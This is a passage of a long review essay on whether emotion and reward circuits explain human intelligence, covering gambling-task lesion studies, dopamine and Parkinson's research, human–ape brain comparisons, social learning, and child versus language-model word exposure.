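To win, a player has to give up decks A and B, which pay more per card. In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with damage that included the vmPFC kept preferring A and B. Elliot took the test several times and never improved.

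Two years later, Damasio's group at Iowa measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players and patients both reacted after wins and losses. With experience, the healthy players also began to react before they drew a card, and more strongly before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients did not. The group interpreted these early reactions as a sign of somatic markers.

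Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then interrupted the game at intervals to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat before bad choices, and to make better ones, before they could explain the game. About three in ten never worked it out and still played well. Half the patients did work it out and still played badly. Bechara and colleagues concluded that an unconscious bias guides good choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without this bias may not be enough. (Silicon Canals has such patients drawing from the bad decks even after someone tells them which decks are bad. In this experiment, the patients who knew had found out by playing.)

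### How much the players knew

The 1997 experiment relied on open questions, such as asking participants to tell the experimenter everything about the game. People often leave things out when answering these, especially hunches they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

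At every interruption, most of the students could identify one of the two best decks, and they did this more reliably than they chose from those decks. Apart from a few early choices that were probably lucky, only two students ever played well without numerical estimates that justified their choices. One was choosing at random, and the other could explain what was wrong with the bad decks. A second group of 20 students answered the original open questions, and their results matched the significant findings from Iowa, so the difference between the first group's results and Iowa's seems to come from the questions.

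Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the new study had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also argued that their theory requires the signals to be emotional but not unconscious. This is consistent with Damasio's original theory, which allowed for both conscious and unconscious signals, but it means giving up the most striking claim of 1997. If players already know which decks are bad, they may sweat because they know it, and the sweating need not guide their choices.

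The Iowa group also asked why people who know the best deck sometimes choose another. Maia and McClelland answered that a sensible player might still sample the other decks to learn more about them. They concede that a player who can report a fact has not necessarily used it to choose. Their result means that an unconscious signal isn't needed to explain players' choices, but it doesn't rule one out.

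### Why the patients keep choosing the bad decks

None of this explains why the patients lose. The Iowa group attributed the losses to "myopia for the future", meaning that the patients chase the $100 and ignore what comes later. Maia and McClelland object that the penalties in this game aren't delayed. Each penalty arrives with its card, so even a player who cared only about the next card should learn to avoid decks A and B.

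The order of the cards suggests a better explanation, which is that patients with vmPFC damage have trouble abandoning an early preference. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty of $1,250, so players have good reason to like it at first, but they have to abandon it to win. *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (Fellows and Farah, 2005) tested this idea by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobes that helps with working memory, also did badly at the original game, but difficulty in abandoning an early preference did not explain their results.

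In a 1994 experiment, Rolls and colleagues taught patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone, then reversed the rule. The patients could say that the rule had changed, but they kept touching the old pattern. Fellows and Farah found a similar problem in patients whose damage was restricted to the vmPFC. In both studies, the patients who were worst at reversals also coped worst with daily life.

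Elliot had no trouble when the rule changed in the card-sorting test, which offered no money. So the difficulty may lie less in following new rules than in giving up something that used to pay. That would fit his staying in a bad business against all advice. It also supports the moderate view that intelligence might need a signal that makes a person drop a plan that has stopped working. The claim that human intelligence depends on these circuits can therefore be true even if Damasio's particular theory is wrong.

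### Is the signal in the body?

The skin-conductance results have another weakness. In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the largest swings. Healthy players still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing them. Their sweating seems to have tracked the variance of the outcomes, much as activity in the insula does, rather than whether the deck was a good choice.

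Damasio's group answered that a marker can flag a good option as well as a bad one. But the brain would then need another signal to distinguish the two, and Maia and McClelland note that the group had not identified one. A study of 96 students also found that the middle third of players learned the game without showing a difference in skin conductance or heart rate between good and bad decks.

Studies of people whose bodies send less information to the brain provide a more direct test, and Dunn and colleagues review several. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys the nerves behind sweating and changes in heart rate, played better than healthy people. People with spinal cords severed at the neck played normally. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces feeling from the body, did slightly worse than normal, but that result had appeared only in conference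 abstracts by the time of the review.

Defenders of the hypothesis can say that the face, hormones or the vagus nerve still carry signals in these patients, or that the brain simulates the signals instead, through the as-if loop. Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis almost impossible to refute, because no patient lacks every route. The as-if loop also weakens the claim about the body, because if the brain can simulate the signals well enough to choose by them, an adult can make good decisions without new signals from the heart or gut.

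Dunn and colleagues conclude that the evidence that the brain areas in Damasio's theory play a role in decision-making is stronger than the evidence for the theory's account of what they do. They also describe a patient, RMB, with damage to the inner left frontal lobe. He played the gambling game badly but reacted normally to emotional pictures, so his poor choices did not come from flat emotions.

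### When damage leads to better choices

In some settings, damage to the emotion circuits helps. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave each player $20 and 20 rounds of betting. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss, with an even chance of losing it or getting $2.50. A $1 bet returns $1.25 on average, so the best policy is to bet every time.

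Fifteen patients with damage to the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex or the insula and nearby cortex bet in 84 per cent of rounds and ended with an average of $25.70. Nineteen healthy players bet in 58 per cent of rounds and ended with an average of $22.80, and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain averaged $20.07. After losing a toss, the healthy players bet less than half the time, while the patients with damaged emotion circuits kept betting as before. These patients were also lucky, since a player who bets 84 per cent of the time at those odds should end with about $24.20 on average.

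In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs studied two people with a rare genetic disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. Most people dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, so they refuse an even chance of winning or losing $20 and often want the possible gain to be nearly twice the possible loss. Neither patient showed much of this loss aversion. Both still responded normally to changes in the average payoff and in the risk, so they had lost a specific bias but could still evaluate a gamble. However, the study had only two patients and used modest sums, and people have better reasons to fear a loss that could leave them unable to pay the rent.

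Patients did well in the coin-toss game by continuing to bet after they lost, but badly in the Iowa game by continuing to draw from decks that had lost them money. The two groups had damage in different places, so the results may have different causes. Even so, reluctance to repeat a losing choice is useful when past losses predict future ones and harmful when they are only bad luck. The emotion circuits seem to give people a rough rule that works better in some environments than in others, and that an ideal reasoner would know when to ignore.

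### Where damage lowers intelligence scores

Single patients can't show which parts of the brain matter most for intelligence tests. In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) compared the locations of 241 patients' brain injuries with their scores for general intelligence, the factor that makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Lower general intelligence was associated with damage to parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, including the frontal pole at the very front of the brain, and to the white matter that connects these regions. The study did not find this association for the amygdala or the vmPFC.

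In a later study of 344 patients, Gläscher and colleagues (2012) found that damage to the vmPFC was associated with poor choices in the gambling game, while damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex was associated with difficulty controlling attention and switching between rules. The two abilities depend on partly different brain tissue, as Elliot's test results would suggest.

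A person can lose much of this circuitry and still score normally on intelligence tests. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* describes patient R, who had a herpes infection in 1980 that damaged the insula, anterior cingulate cortex, inner prefrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He cannot taste or smell and has severe memory loss, but his intelligence is within the normal range. He had been to college before his illness, and the infection largely spared his hypothalamus, brainstem and striatum.

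These results count against the strongest form of the claim that human intelligence depends on the reward and emotion circuits. An adult can solve the problems in an intelligence test without much of the cortical and temporal-lobe part of these circuits. But in a test, the examiner chooses the goal, divides the work into short questions and decides when each one is finished, and Elliot had trouble doing those things himself.

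### Parkinson's disease

Dopamine is harder to study through brain injury because the cells that make it occupy a small area. Parkinson's disease slowly destroys many of these cells, and patients take L-DOPA or similar drugs to make up for the lost dopamine. Researchers can therefore test patients on the same kind of learning with and without medication.

In *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly asked people to choose between two unfamiliar symbols at a time. In one pair, symbol A was correct on 80 per cent of trials and symbol B on 20 per cent. People could learn to choose A because it was usually correct or to avoid B because it was usually wrong. To see which they had learned, the researchers later paired A and B with other symbols. Parkinson's patients off medication were better at avoiding B than at choosing A. Patients on medication were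 better at choosing A, and healthy older people showed no clear difference.

Frank and colleagues explain this with the bursts and dips that Schultz recorded in monkeys. In their model, a burst of dopamine teaches a person to repeat a choice, and a dip teaches them to avoid it. Untreated patients have too little dopamine for strong bursts. Medication restores some of it but also keeps the level up when it should dip, so patients learn less from bad outcomes.

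The medication may affect how patients choose more than how they learn. Tamara Shiner and colleagues (2012) tested the two stages separately and found that medication made little difference while patients learned about the symbols, but helped them pick the best ones when they later used what they had learned. This fits better with the view that dopamine provides motivation than with the view that it drives learning.

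Outside the laboratory, too much dopamine stimulation can be as harmful as too little. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, 17 per cent had a problem such as compulsive gambling, buying or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Sound judgement seems to need a dopamine signal that can fall as well as rise. These patients have other symptoms, and the disease affects more than dopamine, so comparing patients on and off medication is more informative than comparing them with healthy people.

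### Damage before learning

Elliot, patient R and most people with Parkinson's disease fell ill after decades of normal learning. People with damage from infancy are a better test of whether learning language, arithmetic and manners requires these circuits.

*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) described two such people. One had suffered a head injury at 15 months. The other had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months and seemed to recover completely. He reached the usual milestones on time and had only mild behaviour problems in his early school years, but by nine he lacked motivation and had little to do with other children. As adults, both had normal basic cognitive abilities and severely disturbed social behaviour. Elliot had known the social and moral rules he broke,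 but these two had apparently never learned them properly. They failed tests that he had passed, and they judged moral problems much as a young child would, by who might be punished.

If this pattern is general, the prefrontal part of the circuits contributes more to learning how to live among people than to using what one has learned. The damage still did not prevent these two patients from learning to speak and reason. Two cases are also weak evidence for a general rule. *Descartes' Error* mentions an older patient with frontal damage from around birth whose behaviour was always abnormal, which fits the pattern. But *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes GC, an eight-year-old who had lost nearly all function in both frontal lobes. GC had difficulty with abstraction and self-control, but language, memory and social and emotional abilities were considerably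 better preserved. GC may yet develop problems, as the boy with the tumour did, or a young brain may sometimes be able to do the same work in other ways.

### What a lesion can show

Damasio's twelve patients had both flat emotions and poor judgement, but one need not have caused the other. Emotion and judgement may depend on neighbouring tissue, or on the same tissue, so a tumour that destroys it would impair both. Damasio himself considered whether a subtle fault in working memory kept Elliot from holding an option in mind long enough to choose it.

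Few brain injuries are confined to the region researchers want to study. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, lists burst aneurysms, head injuries and tumours as the usual causes of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *The Functional Neuroanatomy of Decision-Making* notes that in some studies of risk-taking, patients' damage extended into the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the temporal poles and the basal forebrain. The size of the injury can change the result. In *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex* (2002), patients with small injuries, limited to the orbitofrontal cortex, played the Iowa game about as well as healthy people but took longer to decide, while those with large frontal injuries took the most risks.

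An injury also cuts the fibres that pass through the damaged area on their way to somewhere else. Peter Rudebeck, Elisabeth Murray and colleagues (2013) showed in monkeys how misleading this can be. Earlier experimenters had removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction and found that the monkeys could no longer cope with reversals. Rudebeck and colleagues injected a toxin that kills cells but spares passing fibres, and their monkeys handled reversals normally. The monkeys still failed to lower their valuation of a food after eating their fill of it. The trouble with reversals in human patients may therefore come partly from cut connections, and only updating a reward's current value may depend on the orbitofrontal cells themselves. (Programmers who switch off chosen units in a language model can at least choose exactly what to remove.)

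Researchers also see an unrepresentative group of patients. Elliot came to Damasio's unit after his life had collapsed and psychotherapy had failed. Someone who recovered from similar surgery and went back to work would have had no reason to go there. A person's judgement may also survive nearly intact after damage that would ruin someone else's. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury much like that of Phineas Gage, the railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod shot through his head in 1848. Doctors tested E.L. over eight years and found no change in his emotions or social behaviour, and he did well on the Iowa game. But his injury was on one side only, and demanding multitasking tests showed his brain working harder to compensate.

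Finally, researchers can test intelligence only in patients who are awake and willing, so the deepest parts of the circuitry remain almost unexamined. Severe damage to the hypothalamus or brainstem often kills or causes coma. Strokes that damage the anterior cingulate cortex and nearby areas on both sides can cause akinetic mutism, in which a person lies awake but hardly moves or speaks, though patient R shows that such damage doesn't always have this effect. After recovering, one patient with akinetic mutism told Damasio that she had not been struggling to speak, because she had had nothing to say. She could not have passed an intelligence test in that state. Her case makes it likely that human thought needs some drive to start it and keep it going, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning itself would have worked if something else had started it.

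## Do these circuits explain why humans outthink other animals?

Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees all have dopamine cells, a hypothalamus, an amygdala and an orbitofrontal cortex. Many of the individual cell types are also shared across species. One class of neuron in the striatum appeared to be unique to primates until *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* reported it in ferrets and pigs. Shared circuits can't by themselves explain why only humans do algebra. These circuits could explain the human advantage only if they changed after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, more than six million years ago, and the change made people better at thinking or learning. The obvious alternative is that humans became more intelligent because their cortex grew.

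### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts the neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Her group estimates that people have about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, people have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans.

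Primates have an advantage over other mammals because they fit more neurons into a given volume. Apart from its size, the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Its ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, and is not the highest. On this account, human ancestors overcame the limit that food supply sets on how many neurons an ape can sustain, and their thinking improved as the number rose.

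The African elephant shows why it matters where a brain's neurons are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's specialised senses and movements. The rest of the brain had about 6 billion, far fewer than the human cortex alone.

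Whales are harder to explain. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. Pilot whales may be cleverer than tests have been able to show, or an animal without hands may have less use for a large cortex. Either way, the number of cortical neurons alone doesn't predict which species will develop science.

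Researchers also disagree about whether the front of the human cortex grew more than the rest. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century figures, in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in people and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But larger primate brains tend to have proportionally larger frontal lobes, so brain size alone could explain the difference. More recent comparisons that allow for brain size don't find that people have more frontal cortex than expected.

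### More copies or new kinds of cell

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers a reason why the cortex could grow so fast. It draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and on recent atlases that sort the cells of the mouse brain by the genes they use. The atlases list thousands of neuron types. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but most types are in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in slightly different proportions.

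Chen and Macosko infer that the two subsystems grow in different ways. The number of cell types rises much more slowly than the number of neurons among the learning regions, but faster among the steering regions. In their explanation, a patch of cortex can learn faces or music depending on the signals it receives, so evolution can add capacity by copying the same circuit, whereas an inborn behaviour needs its own wiring. Swallowing, for instance, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in step with breathing, and a circuit for that can't regulate thirst. The human cortex could therefore expand when the cells that produce its neurons divided more often, without any new type of neuron.

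If Chen and Macosko are right, the human gain in general intelligence came mostly from the learning side. But their paper is a review that has not been peer reviewed, and the atlases are of mice, so they show how cell types are distributed in one species, not what changed between apes and people. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so their agreement with his theory is not independent support for it.

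Their argument also does not rule out a change in human drives. They place compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering subsystem, and note that even the midbrain, an ancient region, has gained new cell types in recent evolution. A few thousand new cells there could change what a child wants to learn while barely changing the neuron count.

### Have the emotion circuits changed size?

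In *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, Nicole Barger and colleagues looked for changes in the size of these structures in humans. They plotted the size of each structure against the size of the cerebral hemispheres in several species of ape, then extended the line to predict its size in an ape with hemispheres as large as a person's. The published percentages are easy to misread because they divide the difference between the actual and predicted human sizes by the actual size, so a hippocampus "50 per cent" above the prediction is twice the predicted size. The table converts the results into multiples of the prediction.

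| Structure | Human size relative to ape prediction | Outside what apes predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 2.0 | Yes |
| Amygdala, lateral nucleus | 1.6 | Yes |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 1.1 | Yes, but smaller than predicted if orangutans are left out |
| Whole amygdala | 1.1 | No |
| Insula | 0.9 | No |
| Striatum | 0.8 | No |
| Medial frontal cortex | 0.8 | Yes |
| Dorsal frontal cortex | 0.8 | Yes |
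| Amygdala, basal nucleus | 0.8 | Just |
| Amygdala, central nucleus | 0.2 | Yes |

These figures don't support the old idea that emotion circuits shrank as intellect grew, but they don't show general growth either. The largest increase is in the hippocampus, which is mainly a memory structure. Orangutans have an unusually small orbitofrontal cortex, and when they are left out of the comparison, the human one is only about 0.8 times the predicted size.

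In the human amygdala, the lateral nucleus grew and the central nucleus shrank. The lateral nucleus receives information about sights and sounds from the temporal lobe, while the central nucleus sends signals to the brainstem that trigger bodily reactions such as a racing heart. Barger and colleagues suggest that more of the human amygdala is devoted to evaluating what a person sees and hears, and less to controlling the body. Neuron counts partly match these changes in size. The lateral nucleus has nearly 60 per cent more neurons than expected for an ape with a similar number in the whole amygdala, but the central nucleus has only 12 per cent fewer, so most of its shrinkage must come from something other than a loss of neurons.

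The human amygdala and hippocampus volumes in this comparison all came from one brain. The larger lateral nucleus might also be a result of cortical growth, since the human temporal lobe expanded and would send it more input. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* connects the enlargement to complex social life and to the emotions that reinforce cultural rules. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from size alone what the extra tissue does.

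The human striatum expanded less than the rest of the brain. Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues (2026) compared brain scans in *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* and found that the whole human brain had 3.71 times the volume of a chimpanzee's, while the striatum had only 1.97 times. Within the striatum, the caudate nucleus expanded more than the putamen. In 1,113 young adults, they found that the expanded parts of the striatum were linked mainly to scores for reasoning and language, whereas negative emotions were linked to parts of the thalamus and globus pallidus that differ little between the species. The link with reasoning and language partly reflects overall brain size, and differences among people need not have the same causes as differences between species. Still, this pattern gives little support to the idea that stronger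 emotions produced better thinking.

### Have the chemical signals changed?

A brain structure that is small relative to the whole brain can still receive a stronger chemical signal. Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2018), in *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, measured chemical messengers in the striatum of people, apes and monkeys after death. The human striatum had more dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y, and less acetylcholine. Scientific American's *Cocktail of Brain Chemicals May Be a Key* reports that chimpanzees and gorillas also have high serotonin, so humans differ more in their combination of high dopamine and low acetylcholine.

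Raghanti and colleagues argue that this profile makes behaviour depend more on external cues, especially social ones. In their account, early human ancestors with the profile were less aggressive and more attentive to each other. This favoured lasting pairs and food sharing, which led to more cooperation and reliance on tradition. Language then gave a further advantage to those most sensitive to others, and the cortex expanded.

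Raghanti told Scientific American that fossils support this order of events, because canine teeth, which male apes use as weapons against each other, shrank before braincases grew. Smaller canines fit an early fall in aggression, but the evidence is indirect, since fossils don't preserve dopamine and canines might have shrunk for other reasons. It is also uncertain how more dopamine would have changed behaviour. Dopamine affects learning and effort as well as social life, so a denser supply could have made human ancestors more persistent, or quicker to learn, without making them friendlier.

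Later work gives mixed support. Hirter, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *The Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Pallidum Exhibit Greater Dopaminergic Innervation in Humans*, found that two more parts of the reward system have denser dopamine fibres in humans than in great apes or monkeys. Raghanti co-wrote the paper, so it extends the original finding but is not an independent check. Buyukkahraman, Caglayan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum*, compared individual cells from people, chimpanzees, two kinds of monkey and several other mammals. Neurons that release acetylcholine tended to be scarcer in people, as the hypothesis would predict, but the researchers concluded that the abundance of cell types did not differ among primates. They did find human changes in the activity of genes involved in synapses and chemical signalling, especially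 in the main neurons of the striatum. If the human reward system changed, the change was probably in how existing cells work.

The sources of dopamine may also have changed. In *Molecular and Cellular Reorganization of Neural Circuits in the Human Lineage*, Sousa, Zhu and colleagues (2017) compared gene activity in 16 brain regions of people, chimpanzees and macaques. They identified a rare type of local neuron that uses the genes for making dopamine. It was more common in the striatum of humans than in that of the other species, and it was present in the human neocortex but absent from that of the other African apes. In a newer study, however, Buyukkahraman and colleagues found that striatal neurons defined by one of these genes occurred mainly in mice. The two studies may have defined the cell type differently, and the newer one did not cover the cortex. Nobody has shown that these cells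 affect how people think.

The dopamine fibres that run from the midbrain to the prefrontal cortex may also differ between humans and other animals. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* argues that brain chemistry explains human thinking better than anatomy does, and cites a greater supply of dopamine to the human prefrontal cortex. But it places the increase in layers III, IV and VI, while *The Development of the Mesoprefrontal Dopaminergic System in Health and Disease* describes fibres concentrated in layer I and layers V to VI. Adult monkeys lack the pattern described in the second paper, but newborn macaques have something like it, so the human pattern might be a juvenile arrangement that persists into adulthood.

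### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Behavioural tests are needed to find out which abilities improved, because anatomy can show only that something changed. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could already talk but had not yet learned to read or started school. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find a reward, or copying the solution to a problem.

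On the physical tests, the children and chimpanzees were both correct about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes between 33 and 36 per cent. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's, so if a larger cortex improved every kind of thinking, the children should have led on both sets of tests.

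The experimenters in this comparison were human, so only the children were tested by a member of their own species. Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal, who both study apes, objected that this could lower the apes' scores, especially on the social tests. The children were also toddlers, while many of the apes were several years older. The benefits of a large cortex might take longer to appear, and by the age of ten the children would have beaten every ape at the physical tests too. But by then they would also have had years of teaching, so it would be unclear whether their lead came from cortex or culture.

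Tomasello explains the result by what he calls shared intentionality. People want to attend to things and pursue goals together. A one-year-old will point at a passing dog just so that someone else looks at it. On his account, this motive comes with a way of thinking, since a child playing a game with an adult must keep in mind their joint goal and each person's part. A child with both the motive and this way of thinking can treat what an adult does as something meant for her to learn, and later as the way "we" do things.

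Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) tested the motive directly. An adult played cooperative games with toddlers and with three young human-raised chimpanzees, then suddenly stopped. The toddlers often tried to get the adult to start again, even when the game offered no prize. The chimpanzees never did. This result did not fully hold up in a larger study. Evan MacLean and Brian Hare (2013) tested 119 chimpanzees and bonobos and found that they did try to restart a ball game with a human partner. When the partner was another ape, however, they preferred to play with the object alone. So apes have some motive to join in, but they seem to direct little of it at other apes, who are their only teachers in the wild.

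Apes with language training show a similar gap. The bonobo Kanzi grew up around people who communicated with him through speech and a board of symbols. When researchers gave him 660 unusual spoken requests, he carried out 72 per cent correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl who took the same test. Although he understood much of what people told him, he used symbols overwhelmingly to ask for things and rarely to comment.

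### Culture and language

A motive to share matters for intelligence because it lets a group accumulate knowledge. In cumulative culture, each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it, until people routinely use skills that none of them could have invented. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and died in a place where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, but without the full preparation that removes a poison from it. Despite their large brains, they could not work out in a few months what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that much of what looks like individual intelligence is knowledge that people get from others.

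Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) compared how knowledge builds up in groups by giving a three-stage puzzle box to chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. Each stage depended on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children talked each other through the steps, copied each other and gave away some of the stickers they won. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this, and the children who received the most help got furthest.

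The difference is not absolute, because chimpanzees can also learn a solution they didn't invent, at least once people have taught it to some of them. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle with chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary for three months, and none solved it. The researchers then trained two of the chimpanzees, and 14 others learned the solution after watching them.

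Language lets people pass on much more, because a speaker can describe what is absent, explain why a step matters and warn against an error nobody present has made. It may also change how an individual thinks. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf Nicaraguans who had created a new sign language at school. The earliest signers had few signs for thinking and knowing, and as adults many failed a test of predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later they had learned such signs from younger signers, and their scores had improved. These adults had human brains and enough desire to communicate that they helped invent a language, but some of their reasoning about other minds apparently depended on learning signs for mental states.

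### A small change in motive and a large cortex

The cortical and social-motive explanations are compatible. A chimpanzee with a human-sized cortex but little interest in what others know would have to work out most things alone, while one with human motives and its present cortex might watch eagerly but be unable to remember or combine much of what it saw. The combined hypothesis is that a modest change in what human ancestors found rewarding led them to watch, copy and teach, which allowed useful knowledge to accumulate. A larger cortex would then have been worth the food it consumed because there was more to learn. Raghanti and colleagues propose one version of this sequence.

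An experiment on foxes shows that the first step is possible. Breeders in Siberia spent many generations selecting foxes only for being unafraid of people and friendly to them. Brian Hare and colleagues (2005) found that kits from this line followed human pointing as well as dog puppies did, and better than ordinary fox kits. A change in emotional reactions had improved a social ability without requiring a larger brain.

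But the foxes did not develop a culture, and friendliness alone does not seem to be enough in bonobos either. Bonobos are generally more tolerant than chimpanzees, and Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2010 that they did better on some tests of understanding others. Chimpanzees did better with tools, and in the wild they have a much richer set of tool traditions. Williams syndrome, a rare condition caused by missing genes, makes people unusually eager to approach strangers, and most people who have it also have an intellectual disability. This is only weak evidence that a strong social drive does not bring high general ability, because the missing genes affect much more than social drive.

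The combined hypothesis explains more than either part alone. Cortical growth doesn't explain the toddlers' uneven scores, and social motives don't explain how people master what others teach them. The weak point is the link to particular circuits. There is good evidence that children are more eager than apes to share attention and teach each other, and some evidence that human reward and emotion circuits differ from those of apes, but nobody has connected the two. Tomasello's theory also requires new ways of representing joint goals, which might well depend on the cortex. Altered reward circuits may therefore have helped people learn from each other, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that these circuits explain the human lead by themselves.

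Raghanti and her colleague Owen Lovejoy have planned a useful test using the brains of apes whose behaviour was recorded during their lives. They predict more striatal dopamine in monogamous species and more acetylcholine in aggressive ones. To be relevant to intelligence, the test would also need records of how readily each ape learned from others. If dopamine correlated with social learning even among apes with equally large brains, that would support a role for motive. If it correlated only with persistence or activity, that would count against the social version of the hypothesis.

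Barger's result needs a similar check in more than one human brain, with the lateral nucleus measured relative to the temporal lobe instead of the whole hemisphere. If the nucleus is no larger than expected for a temporal lobe of that size, its enlargement would be a by-product of cortical growth. To address the behavioural question, researchers would need to have children and apes watch members of their own species and reward both equally for copying, so that a lack of interest isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. If apes then copied as well as children, the difference would lie mainly in what each species finds rewarding. If they still fell far behind, motivation could not be the whole explanation.

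## Do inborn rewards explain why people learn from so little data?

A thirteen-year-old can follow an argument, learn a card game in an evening and understand nearly everything adults say to her. She has needed far less language to do so than a large language model, a program trained mostly to predict the next word in a huge body of text. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child meets between 100 million and 1 billion words by that age, while developers train large models on about 10 trillion. If inborn rewards explain the difference, they matter to intelligence in a way that brain damage in adults would hardly reveal. Elliot, for example, had done most of his learning before his tumour.

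### How big the gap is

Estimates of what children hear vary a good deal. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, give no more than 100 million for most children by the same age. All three papers rely on a 2017 study in which Jill Gilkerson and colleagues made day-long recordings of young children's surroundings, so the differences come from how each team extrapolated. Taking 10 trillion words for the model, it has had at least 10,000 times as much text as the teenager, and perhaps 400,000 times as much. (Engineers usually count tokens, which are often only parts of words, so a token count for the same text comes out somewhat higher.)

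Some of that text gives large models their breadth of knowledge. A large model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in many languages, which no teenager can do. To compare how well models and children learn, researchers have to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters. They have done this since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train the best model with a limit of either 10 million or 100 million words.

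*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collected results from the competition and related work. The most common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Learner | Words in training text | Score on BLiMP |
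|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | n/a | about 90% |

On common grammar, then, the best model on a child's ration comes within a few points of people. Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar. GPT-2 scored 65 per cent on a test of these after 10 million words, and it barely beat guessing on the part about forming questions. More text didn't help with that part. Children seem to handle syntax much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard something like 50 million words. (That figure is itself higher than 7 million a year would allow.)

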